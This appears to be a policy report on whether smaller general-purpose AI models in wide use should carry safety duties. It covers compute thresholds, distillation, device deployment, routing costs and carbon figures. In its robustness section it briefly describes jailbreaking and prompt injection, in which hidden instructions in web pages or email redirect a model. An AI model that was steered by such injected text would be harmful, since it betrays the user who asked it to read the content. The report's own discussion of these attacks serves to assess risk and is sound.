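# Robustness requirements for smaller AI models deployed at wide scale

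## Which models are in question, and what has to be decided

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, translating, summarising documents and writing code. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Developers also offer smaller models, which cost less to run, use less energy and sometimes fit on a phone. Much everyday work does not need a frontier model, and companies are moving it to smaller ones.

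Safety rules for general-purpose models have mostly targeted the most advanced ones. Their duties typically begin when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, or when the model shows a dangerous ability. A smaller model can meet neither condition and still answer questions for millions of people, so lawmakers have to decide whether wide use should also trigger these duties.

### What makes a model smaller

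A model can be considered small because it has few parameters, took little computation to train, costs little to run, or needs only a modest machine. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Language models with fewer than about forty billion parameters are small by a common convention, while the largest have more than a trillion. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Running cost covers the chips, memory and electricity used to produce each answer.

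The machine matters because a phone has a hard limit on memory. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a benchmark of language models on current phones, defines "small" by memory use alone. A model counts as small if the compressed model and the memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) fit together in 8 gigabytes.

For language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

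training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most heavily regulated class once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times as much as this model uses. To reach that threshold with 8 billion parameters, a developer would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens.

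In the annex to its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) applied the same formula to several unnamed models. Four of them appear here alongside the 8-billion-parameter case.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 77 |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 27 |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 56 |
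| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 133 |
| 8 billion (worked above) | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 |

The model with 600 million parameters took more training compute than the one with 3.8 billion, because its developers trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. The Commission asks providers for compute estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size could make a comparison this close uncertain, but it wouldn't matter for a fourteenfold gap.

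Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to speed and quality. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) tested nine models of between 135 million and 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice questions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67 per cent, while StableLM Zephyr, with 3 billion, scored 54 per cent. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model took nearly three times as long per answer as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, though software may explain some of the difference. The questions come from only 158 distinct stems and require a one-letter reply, so the ranking may well change in open conversation.

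Some designs make even the parameter count ambiguous. The larger of Apple's two on-device language models for 2026 has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. The phone keeps the full set in flash storage and loads what it needs into working memory. The model therefore takes up as much storage as other 20-billion-parameter models but uses much less arithmetic for each answer. Putting 20 billion into the formula above would probably overstate its training compute, since the formula assumes that every parameter is always active.

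Outsiders often know only the price and speed of hosted models, which run in a provider's data centre. French-Owen (2026), in *Small Models Have Arrived*, calls OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna small on those grounds. Building a personalised news page with it cost about $0.10, compared with about $1 with the previous generation of models. This is one person's favourite test task, so it is weak evidence of what the average request costs.

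Because the measures disagree, "smaller model" works best as a relative term for a general-purpose model well below the frontier of its day in parameters, training compute or running cost, whether it runs in a data centre or on a device. Compact models have improved rapidly, as Cersosimo notes, so a smaller model is not necessarily weak by the standards of a few years ago. The frontier also keeps moving, so a fixed compute threshold does not track it for long. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

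### Distillation, quantisation and open weights

Distillation makes a smaller model by training it to imitate the outputs of a larger, more powerful one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the smaller model the "student" and the larger one the "teacher". The student can learn much of the teacher's behaviour with far less computation than the teacher needed, but it may also pick up some of the teacher's weaknesses. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the developers of Apple's widely used 2026 models distilled them from Google's Gemini models.

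Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must count the compute used to generate training data with the teacher model, if that data is not public, but need not count the compute used to train the teacher. The total for a distilled model can therefore leave out most of the computation its abilities depend on.

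Quantisation means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, so that it needs less memory and energy. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which is more than the 12 gigabytes in either of the phones that Artificial Analysis uses. At 4 bits it takes up 4 gigabytes and fits. Quantisation doesn't change the parameter count or the original training compute, but it rounds the parameters, which can change some answers. Test results for the original model therefore may not fully apply to the version on the phone. Apple deals with the rounding by simulating the lower precision during training, so that the model can adapt to it.

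An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (mainly weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Such models are valuable to people and institutions with modest budgets. Cersosimo, for instance, retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a mid-range graphics processor and raised its score by 26 percentage points on 108 questions held back for testing. However, providers have less control over open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that it can run where no one monitors it. The model people use may therefore differ from the one its provider tested.

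### Where people meet smaller models in late 2026

Gemini Nano, the model Google builds into Android phones, has the clearest published figure for how widely a small model is deployed. According to The Decoder, Google's April 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4*, gives the figure as more than 140 million devices. The model powers features such as suggested replies and audio summaries. Its successor, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Gemma 4, Google's openly licensed model family. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* describes two phone-sized versions, one three times as fast as the other. The suggested uses include checking a comment against a forum's rules and working out how much to save from each pay cheque, which is already a kind of financial advice.

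Apple's smaller on-device language model has 3 billion parameters, and the company runs larger models on servers for harder requests. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* says app developers can directly access the same on-device model that powers the phone's own features. This means many apps can rely on one model that their users have never heard of.

Browsers have become a common way for models to reach PCs. Chrome can download a version of Gemini Nano, a file of about 4 gigabytes, which supports scam detection, writing help and form filling, according to The Verge's *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026). *Expanding built-in AI to more devices with Chrome* (Sweeny, Beaufort and Sullivan, 2025) announced in October 2025 that the model would also run on computers without a suitable graphics chip. Chrome's user base is still a poor guide to the model's. Google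 never sent the model to everyone, and installation depends on the hardware, the account and the websites a person has visited, according to Ars Technica's *Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new* (2026).

Google's *Model management in Chrome* says that the browser checks for a new version of the model every time it starts and downloads it in the background, and that a website's own code cannot detect which version a visitor has. Improvements reach users quickly this way, but a website owner who tested a feature in March may be relying on a different model in June without knowing it.

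Hosted smaller models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, are harder to count because one product may use several models. Routing, which sends easy requests to a smaller model and hard ones to a larger model, makes counting harder still. *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026) describes a tool that lets an Android app prefer either the on-device model or the cloud, or use only one of them. A person using such an app may talk to two models within a minute without noticing.

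All of this makes it difficult for outsiders to establish a model's reach, the number of people who directly interact with it in a given period. The 140 million figure counts devices on which Gemini Nano is available, and some of their owners may never use it. Hardware forecasts are even weaker evidence, because they only indirectly indicate how people will use their phones. Wang (2026), in *AI phones could exceed half of smartphone shipments by 2027*, expects manufacturers to bring AI features to mid-range handsets even as memory prices rise. Still, at least one smaller model is available to well over a hundred million people, and that number is rising.

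### Robustness and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues define robustness as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", including under deliberate attack. A rule needs a definition that an inspector can measure against. Here, robustness is how far a model keeps behaving acceptably when inputs are unusual, varied, faulty or hostile. Its failure rate is the share of requests on which it behaves unacceptably under a stated test. A failure rate means little without the test, because the same model can fail rarely on one set of inputs and often on another.

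Ordinary variation is the range of ways people ask for the same thing. They use different words and languages, and some write three lines where others write a page. All of these inputs are valid, and a robust model handles them about equally well. Current models do not fully manage this. Bengio and colleagues note that models do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

Faulty input has something missing or wrong, like a scanned letter with an unreadable figure or a question about a medicine that leaves out the patient's age. The best response is often to ask for the missing fact or decline to guess, and a test that only scores right answers won't measure whether a model does this.

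Hostile input comes from someone who wants the model to misbehave. In jailbreaking, the user words a request to get past the model's safeguards. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user, so the user may be an innocent victim. French-Owen, who is enthusiastic about small models, still lists safety against prompt injection among the work needed before businesses can use them widely.

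A random sample of real requests can show how often a model fails on ordinary variation and faulty input, but not how often it fails on hostile input, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works. They can then reuse that prompt on other copies of the same model. A low average failure rate is therefore much less reassuring about determined attackers than about careless users.

Systemic risk needs similar care, because the term has two meanings in this field. For Bengio and colleagues, systemic risks arise from the way AI development and deployment change human behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from AI capabilities. One of their examples is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A modest model in very wide use could plainly contribute to that. (Elsewhere in the same report they link systemic risks to the spread of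 "highly capable" AI, which makes the fit with smaller models less certain.)

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact. Because this definition is based on what a model can do, a smaller model might pose no systemic risk under the Act while posing one in the broader sense.

### The decision, with an example

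The decision is whether wide use alone justifies safety duties for a non-frontier model and, if so, which ones.

There are good reasons for tying duties to frontier models. The most capable models are the most likely to bring new and severe dangers, such as real help with biological weapons. Training compute is also a convenient measure for regulators, because a developer can estimate it before release, whereas nobody knows a model's reach until people start using it. Finally, testing costs money, and heavy duties on a cheap model could cancel the savings that made it attractive.

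The main argument for counting reach is that a failure too rare to notice in any one conversation happens regularly over hundreds of millions of requests. Many services that depend on the same model may also fail together.

A model's reach should probably be considered together with the kind of use and the measured failure rate, not by itself. A bad suggested reply to a text message wastes a second of the reader's time, however many phones carry the model, while a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine can put someone in hospital.

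The possible duties range from light to heavy. A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, might have to publish failure rates for the version people actually use, or repeat its tests after every update. A deployer, the company that uses the model in its own service, might have to watch for failures and report serious ones. A duty to withdraw a faulty model would work well for a hosted service, but the provider of an open-weight model could not withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

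In a hypothetical example, a company runs an advice assistant with 10 million users who each send 20 requests a month, for a total of 200 million. A frontier model currently answers all of them, and the company proposes to replace it with a smaller one. The users would keep the same app and ask the same questions. If safety duties apply to the frontier model because of its training compute, but not to the smaller model, the service would then run on a model without those duties, even though it would reach just as many people.

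The company can answer that the smaller model is cheaper, uses less energy and may do as well on most requests. To judge that answer, a regulator would need to know how large the savings are, how much more often the smaller model fails, and how those failures affect the people who act on the advice.

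## Measuring the money saved by a smaller model

Companies that host models usually charge by the token, and charge more for the text the model generates than for the text the customer sends. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, lists OpenAI's frontier model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model. Luna therefore costs one-eightieth as much per token. The gap is much narrower at some other companies.

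| Company | Larger model | Input / output price per million tokens | Smaller model | Input / output price per million tokens | Price ratio, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 / $40.00 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 80 / 80 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 / $20.00 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | 4 / 4 |
| DeepSeek (off-peak) | V4-Pro | $0.66 / $1.98 | V4.1-Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | 4.4 / 3.3 |
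| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.435 / $0.87 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | 3.1 / 3.1 |

Franzen lists the DeepSeek and Xiaomi prices and puts Opus 5.5 at twice the price of GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, which costs $2 and $10. The Haiku price is from July, when Willison (2026) called Haiku Anthropic's cheapest model.

### Cost per completed task

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap answer, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, costs $1.40 and $4.40 per million tokens, less than GPT-6 Sol. Yet in Fronset's *GPT-6 Luna Ties GPT-6 Sol on Financial Scenario Analysis*, one run of the task cost $0.14 with GLM-5.3 and $0.04 with Sol, and their quality scores were too close to separate. Druva, a data-protection company, says a model that reasons at length can produce ten to twenty times as many tokens for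 the same job. Agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps, add to the bill by resending much of the earlier conversation at each step.

Cheap answers also vary a lot in quality. In the same test by Fronset, which sells this kind of comparison, GPT-6 Luna scored 8.63 out of 10 at $0.0017 a run, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano scored 5.49 at $0.0012. A buyer who looked only at price would choose the Nvidia model to save $0.0005 a run.

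A better measure divides everything the operator spends by the work that comes out right:

cost per acceptably completed task = (first attempts + retries + escalation to a larger model + human checking + a share of development) ÷ tasks completed acceptably

*The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026), published by the database company ClickHouse, tested a range of models on 201 questions about the company's own data. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 76.6 per cent correctly for $52 in total, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 percentage points lower for $1. That works out at about 34 cents per correct answer for Fable and less than one cent for DeepSeek.

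DeepSeek saved $51 compared with the frontier model but gave about 22 more wrong answers, a saving of roughly $2.30 per extra error. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, that pays for about three and a half minutes of an analyst's time. If finding and fixing an error takes longer, the frontier model is cheaper. The saving per extra error is often more useful for a decision than the cost per success, since a very cheap model can have an excellent cost per success and still fail many people.

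As an illustration, a request to the advice assistant costs $0.02 with the frontier model and $0.002 with the smaller one. At 200 million requests a month, the smaller model cuts the bill from $4.0 million to $0.4 million, saving $3.6 million. Both per-request costs are reasonable at current prices. At Astra's rates, $0.02 pays for 500 input tokens and 400 output tokens. Luna would handle the same tokens for $0.00025, so $0.002 would also cover longer answers or a more expensive small model. The $3.6 million saving assumes that nobody needs to retry, check or escalate anything.

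### How routing works

Many operators use routing to keep most of the saving without relying on the small model for everything. In one common design, often called a cascade, the small model always goes first:

1. The small model answers the request.
2. Software calculates a confidence score for the answer, often from the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold that the operator has chosen.
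4. If the score is high enough, the user receives the answer. If not, the request goes to the larger model, and the operator pays for both attempts.

Raising the threshold sends more requests to the larger model, which costs more and usually catches more mistakes. The threshold may also need to differ between languages, because a model's confidence can be a better indicator of whether its answer is correct in one language than in another. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tests confidence-based routing across tasks and languages. It pairs models from the same family, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, so that they differ mainly in size.

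Another design uses a router to choose the model before either one answers. That avoids paying for two answers, but the router has to judge how hard a question is from its wording alone. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) points out that the router's own computation adds cost and delay. It also cites an estimate that routing can save more than $150,000 a year at 100,000 queries a day, or about 0.4 cents a query.

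Suppose the advice assistant uses a cascade and escalates 15 per cent of requests. Every request costs $0.002 for the first attempt, and 15 per cent of them cost another $0.02, so the average is $0.002 + 0.15 × $0.02 = $0.005. The monthly bill is $1.0 million and the saving is $3.0 million. Routing would save money as long as the operator escalated fewer than 90 per cent of requests, so even a cautious threshold would leave a saving. Human checking could eliminate the saving much more easily. If a check cost $1, checking just 1.5 per cent of requests would cost $3.0 million.

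The confidence score and the correctness of the answer can combine in four ways:

| Small model's answer | Confidence score | What the user receives | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | The right answer | $0.002 |
| Right | Low | The larger model's answer, probably also right | $0.022 |
| Wrong | Low | The larger model's answer, which may correct the mistake | $0.022 |
| Wrong | High | The wrong answer | $0.002 |

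The last row is the dangerous one. The score reflects the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong figure. A wrong answer that looks right therefore triggers no escalation and gives the user no particular reason to ask again, so the operator's accounts show the request as a success.

Some systems ask the same model several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. This works only if the mistakes vary. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* looked at tasks that GPT and Claude models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. About 74 per cent of the time, every failed run missed the same field in the same way. Tasks that a model always failed usually still failed with a newer version or a higher reasoning setting, so escalation may not help either. Toloka sells AI training data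 and evaluation, so it has an interest in finding such faults, but the pattern is a good reason to test retries before counting them as a safeguard.

Published tests of routers have mixed results. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tried four open-source routers on 100 simulated customer-service sessions. A cheap model alone succeeded in 54 per cent of the sessions, and a mid-priced model alone in 81 per cent. Two of the routers did no better than the cheap model. A third reached 81 per cent by choosing the mid-priced model almost every time, and cost $0.2555 per outcome, compared with $0.0047 for one of the cheap routers. The fourth spread its requests over cheap, mid-priced and strong models and succeeded in 73 per cent of sessions, fewer than the mid-priced model alone.

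The third router's extra spending is about 93 cents per additional success. A bank would pay that to avoid a botched transfer, but a shop might not pay it to avoid a clumsy reply about opening hours.

Routing can also improve quality when models have different strengths. On *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of financial research questions, choosing among ten models based on the type of work and source raised scores by about 4.5 percentage points over the best single model. A perfect choice for every question would have added about 13 points, so routers could still improve a lot.

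### Matching a frontier model in banking

The most recent evidence for large savings comes from *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, published 4 December 2026), an experiment that used a banking benchmark to test whether better instructions could make up for using a cheaper model. Nambiar reasoned that the same prompt can leave different models open to different failures, so a small model might fail partly because someone wrote its instructions for another model.

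Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, also routed difficult situations to a larger model. At each of three budget settings, Nambiar measured the full cost of inference (running the models) and the success rate on holdout tasks, which were kept out of the tuning. Holdout tasks matter because instructions tend to look good on the tasks used to tune them.

A request to the advice assistant would cost $0.0014 at 7 per cent of the frontier cost. The illustrative figure of $0.005 with escalation, a quarter of the frontier cost, therefore looks conservative.

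Other tests support the view that instructions matter this much. In Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, rewriting long policies as short steps with yes-or-no decisions raised GPT-5-mini's success by 22 per cent and cut the number of tasks it failed in both attempts from six to three. Not Diamond's *Better Models, Worse Results* (2025) describes a prompt for sorting banking queries that scored 80 per cent when moved unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4 and 89 per cent after adaptation. Not Diamond sells software that adapts prompts, so its example is probably favourable.

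Nambiar's costs exclude developers' time. Not Diamond says engineers spend up to 40 hours adapting a prompt by hand, which would cost $4,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The advice assistant saves that much in about an hour. A small firm with 10,000 requests a month and the same saving of 1.5 cents a request would need more than two years to save $4,000, and might have to adapt the prompt again long before then.

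The method also depends on telling successful runs from failed ones, which can be fairly easy for banking tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes τ-Banking, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in which a model helps a simulated customer and can change records in a database. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Advice can't be checked this way. Someone who receives poor guidance on a pension may not discover it for years, and a company can't use failures it doesn't know about to tune its prompts.

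A claim that a small model matches a frontier model also needs to include the frontier model's success rate. In July, *Learning on the Job* put published frontier results on τ-Banking at around 25 per cent for a single attempt, so a small model that matched them would still fail about three customers in four. The frontier figure was about 40 per cent when the model was given the necessary documents.

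### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argues that small models should handle much of the work in agents. Most agents send every request to one large general-purpose model. Many of these requests are simple, such as picking a tool, filling in a form or summarising a search result, and don't need a model with such broad abilities. The paper outlines a way to convert existing agents to use small models for this work.

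Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it publishes small models, including the Nemotron family, and cheaper agents could lead to many more agents running on its chips. The argument still deserves to be judged on its merits, and several later results support it.

Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* that a small model trained specifically to call software tools outperformed much larger ones. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha of Airbnb compared models on 10,000 examples of content that might break the company's pricing rules. Their specially trained model, with 2 billion effective parameters, matched the quality of frontier models at roughly 1 per cent of the cost.

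General-purpose small models have improved too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, for $1.33. Three months earlier the larger GPT-5.5 had scored 84.36 per cent for $33.27. In OpenAI's *Builder's guide to GPT-5.6*, the explanation is that a small model can often catch up with an older large one by doing more computation on each answer. (These comparisons use the previous generation of large models, which flatters the small ones.)

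The main weakness in the case for small specialised models is that much of the evidence comes from narrow tasks. Gattupalli notes in *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review* that most of it comes from extracting a single field from a document. Specialised models also need training data. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) beat frontier models at filtering financial documents in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, but they relied on examples labelled by experts, which many companies would struggle to afford.

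Live tests are rarer, and they don't always use a demanding comparison. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model at a large US financial institution had a query resolution rate 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's across 3,297 interactions. Backbase developed the model and ran the study, and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the results came out.

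Two models that look almost equal in a test of single steps can also perform very differently when an agent takes many steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent a step, that falls to about 54 per cent.

Running a small model privately isn't always cheaper. A company that buys its own hardware pays for it even when it sits idle, while a hosting company can keep its machines busy with other customers' requests. Companies that use cheap hosted models like Luna largely avoid paying for idle hardware.

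*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that strongly favours small models, still recommends larger ones for the hardest cases, including "safety-critical judgment requiring nuanced understanding". This seems about right. An advice assistant could use a small model to find the relevant page of a benefits guide and a larger one to decide whether a particular person should give up a benefit. Much of the saving would remain, provided the router correctly identified which requests needed the larger model.

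### Who gets the money

Lower costs make some products possible for the first time. French-Owen's personalised daily news page would have cost about $30 a month with the previous generation of models, more than most people would pay. With GPT-5.6 Luna it costs about $3. French-Owen argues that token costs explain why so few consumer AI companies have appeared.

Smaller organisations also benefit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 4B helps Levro build a model training platform* describes how Levro, an online bank for businesses, built its customer agent on a 4-billion-parameter model, partly to reduce cost. The article is promotional, but the choice is plausible for a young company.

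According to *FiMI* (2026), the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs much of the country's payment infrastructure, based its financial model on one with 24 billion parameters because it needed good Hindi and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), low running costs, quick responses and a flexible licence. An institution in a poorer country may have similar needs and a much smaller budget. Retraining a small open-weight model can keep the cost down, though Cersosimo advises using the retrained model only where tests show it is good enough.

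All this is fairly good evidence that cheap models widen access, but much weaker evidence that people in low-income countries earn more or get better public services as a result, since adopting a model is only the first step. Still, a rule that made small models much more expensive to offer could hurt the organisations with the fewest alternatives.

How much of the saving a provider passes on depends on competition. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 per cent while cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that engineering work reduced its serving costs by 20 per cent. That work can't explain the whole price cut, so OpenAI was probably also passing on earlier savings or accepting a thinner margin. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*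 reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

This competition mainly helps the businesses that buy tokens. Their customers gain only if those businesses cut prices or offer more for the same money. Sometimes they do. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says that the company's lower prices also reduce how much each use of the cheaper models counts against some paid subscriptions. But the users of an advice app may not know that it has changed models, and would then be unlikely to demand a discount. Without strong competition, the operator would keep most of the $3.0 million. If it passed on all of it, each of its 10 million users would gain 30 cents a month.

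## Measuring the carbon saved, and what extra use takes back

A model that costs a tenth as much to run may not use a tenth of the electricity, because prices also reflect competition, profit margins and the cost of chips. The carbon saving therefore needs its own calculation:

energy per request = (AI chips + rest of the server + idle machines) × data-centre overhead

carbon per request = energy per request × carbon intensity of the electricity + a share of hardware manufacture + a share of training

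### From electricity to carbon

Google has published the most detailed figures for a working service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run Gemini, the company's AI assistant. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours (Wh), the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh, and spare machines kept on for surges in demand used 0.02 Wh. Cooling and power conversion raise the total from 0.22 Wh to 0.24 Wh, based on a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, which is the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the electricity that reaches its computers. Metering only the AI chips would miss about two-fifths of the 0.24 Wh.

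Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and companies can calculate it in two ways. The location-based method uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grid. The market-based method gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. Google's 2024 figure was 345 grams per kWh by the location-based method and 94 grams by the market-based method. Google uses the market-based figure, which gives 0.023 grams for the median prompt, while the location-based figure would give 0.083 grams.

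The choice between market-based and location-based accounting also affects the trend. Between 2023 and 2024 Google's market-based figure fell by 30 per cent and its location-based figure by only 6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the company's purchases of clean energy. How much those purchases cut emissions depends on whether they lead to new clean power stations.

Hardware manufacture and some direct emissions add 0.010 grams per prompt. That is about 30 per cent of the market-based total and about a tenth of the location-based total.

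Google leaves out training. A provider could include it by dividing the emissions from training by the number of requests the model answers before it is retired. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that training the company's Large 2 model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e (carbon dioxide plus other greenhouse gases, converted to the same unit). A 400-token response from its assistant emits 1.14 grams, so the total equals the emissions from about 18 billion such responses. A service with 200 million requests a month would take about seven and a half years to send that many. Training alone emitted less, but nobody outside Mistral can tell how much less because, as Willison complains, the company did not separate training from use.

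In the illustrative example, the advice assistant uses 1 Wh per request with the frontier model and 0.1 Wh with the smaller one, including overhead. At 200 million requests a month, switching to the smaller model cuts energy use from 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) to 20 MWh. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, saving 180 MWh avoids 72 tonnes of CO2 a month, or about 7 grams per user.

Those 72 tonnes leave out training, which is reasonable if both models already exist, because switching between them doesn't change the emissions from training either one. If the company trained a new model for the purpose, it would have to subtract the training emissions from the saving. Training the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At an assumed 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, including overhead, that would use 400 MWh and emit 160 tonnes, a little over two months of the saving. A distilled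 model's emissions should arguably also include part of its teacher's training emissions.

### Why the published figures disagree

Elsworth and colleagues also list other companies' figures and outside estimates, which differ by a factor of ten or more for similar chat prompts. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

| What the figure describes | Published figure | What is missing |
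|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google) | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g CO2e | Training, users' devices, outside networks |
| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh | Any account of the method |
| Typical GPT-4o query (Epoch AI, a research group) | 0.3 Wh | Direct measurement, since this is an estimate |
| 400-token response from Le Chat (Mistral) | 1.14 g CO2e | Users' devices, and an energy figure |
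| Correct answer to a competition maths problem (open-weight models) | 1.5 to 50 Wh | Everything except the AI chips |

Mistral's 1.14 grams is nearly 40 times Google's 0.03. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Mistral used the location-based method for electricity emissions. Google's figure would be about 0.09 grams by the same method, which would shrink the gap to about twelvefold. The rest may come from differences in models, chips, grids or response length, but the companies haven't published enough to separate these effects.

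The Gemini figure is also a median. A few prompts use far more energy than the rest, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would understate Google's total. An operator estimating its own emissions needs the mean.

Providers appear to have published nothing as detailed since. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures from OpenAI and Google in late October. Sustainable AI Group's independent *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, estimates the energy use of closed models by measuring open ones that perform similarly. Its estimates include idle machines, cooling, and the construction of hardware and data centres. By default, it assumes a gas-powered data centre with a carbon intensity of 640 grams per kWh and a PUE of 1.45. For the same electricity at the server, these settings give about nine times as much carbon as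 Google's market-based settings.

The dashboard also gives every model the same number of tokens to process, which makes the comparison cleaner but hides differences in answer length. A small model that writes needlessly long answers would look as efficient as one that answers concisely.

The last row of the table comes from *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* by Yang and Armour (2026), who metered 86 models on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. Size was an unreliable guide to energy use, which had only a weak to moderate correlation with the number of active parameters (0.28 to 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). Mistral, by contrast, reports that a model ten times bigger has roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens. In Yang and Armour's tests, the number of tokens a model generated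 was a better guide (0.70 to 0.79), though ranking models by it still put about a fifth of pairs in the wrong order.

In one comparison of two models of similar total size, Granite-4.2-30b scored 77.6 when reasoning at length before each answer. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which activates only about 4 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.5 without reasoning and used about one twenty-seventh of the energy.

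### How much work could small models take over?

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tests how many requests could move from large models in data centres to smaller ones on people's own machines. It covers more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, eight kinds of chip, and a million standalone questions. Half the questions come from real chats, and half require scientific or technical reasoning. Another language model judged whether each local chat answer was at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and compared each reasoning answer with a reference answer.

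The best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3 per cent of the questions, up from 23.2 per cent for the best one in 2023. If each question went to whichever local model handled it best, the figure would be 88.7 per cent, but that is a ceiling because it depends on knowing in advance which model will succeed. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters in total. It runs on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory but is far too large for a phone.

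Local models did much worse on the kind of question an advice assistant might face. On business and finance, at least one local model succeeded on 97.8 per cent of chat queries but only 55.3 per cent of reasoning questions.

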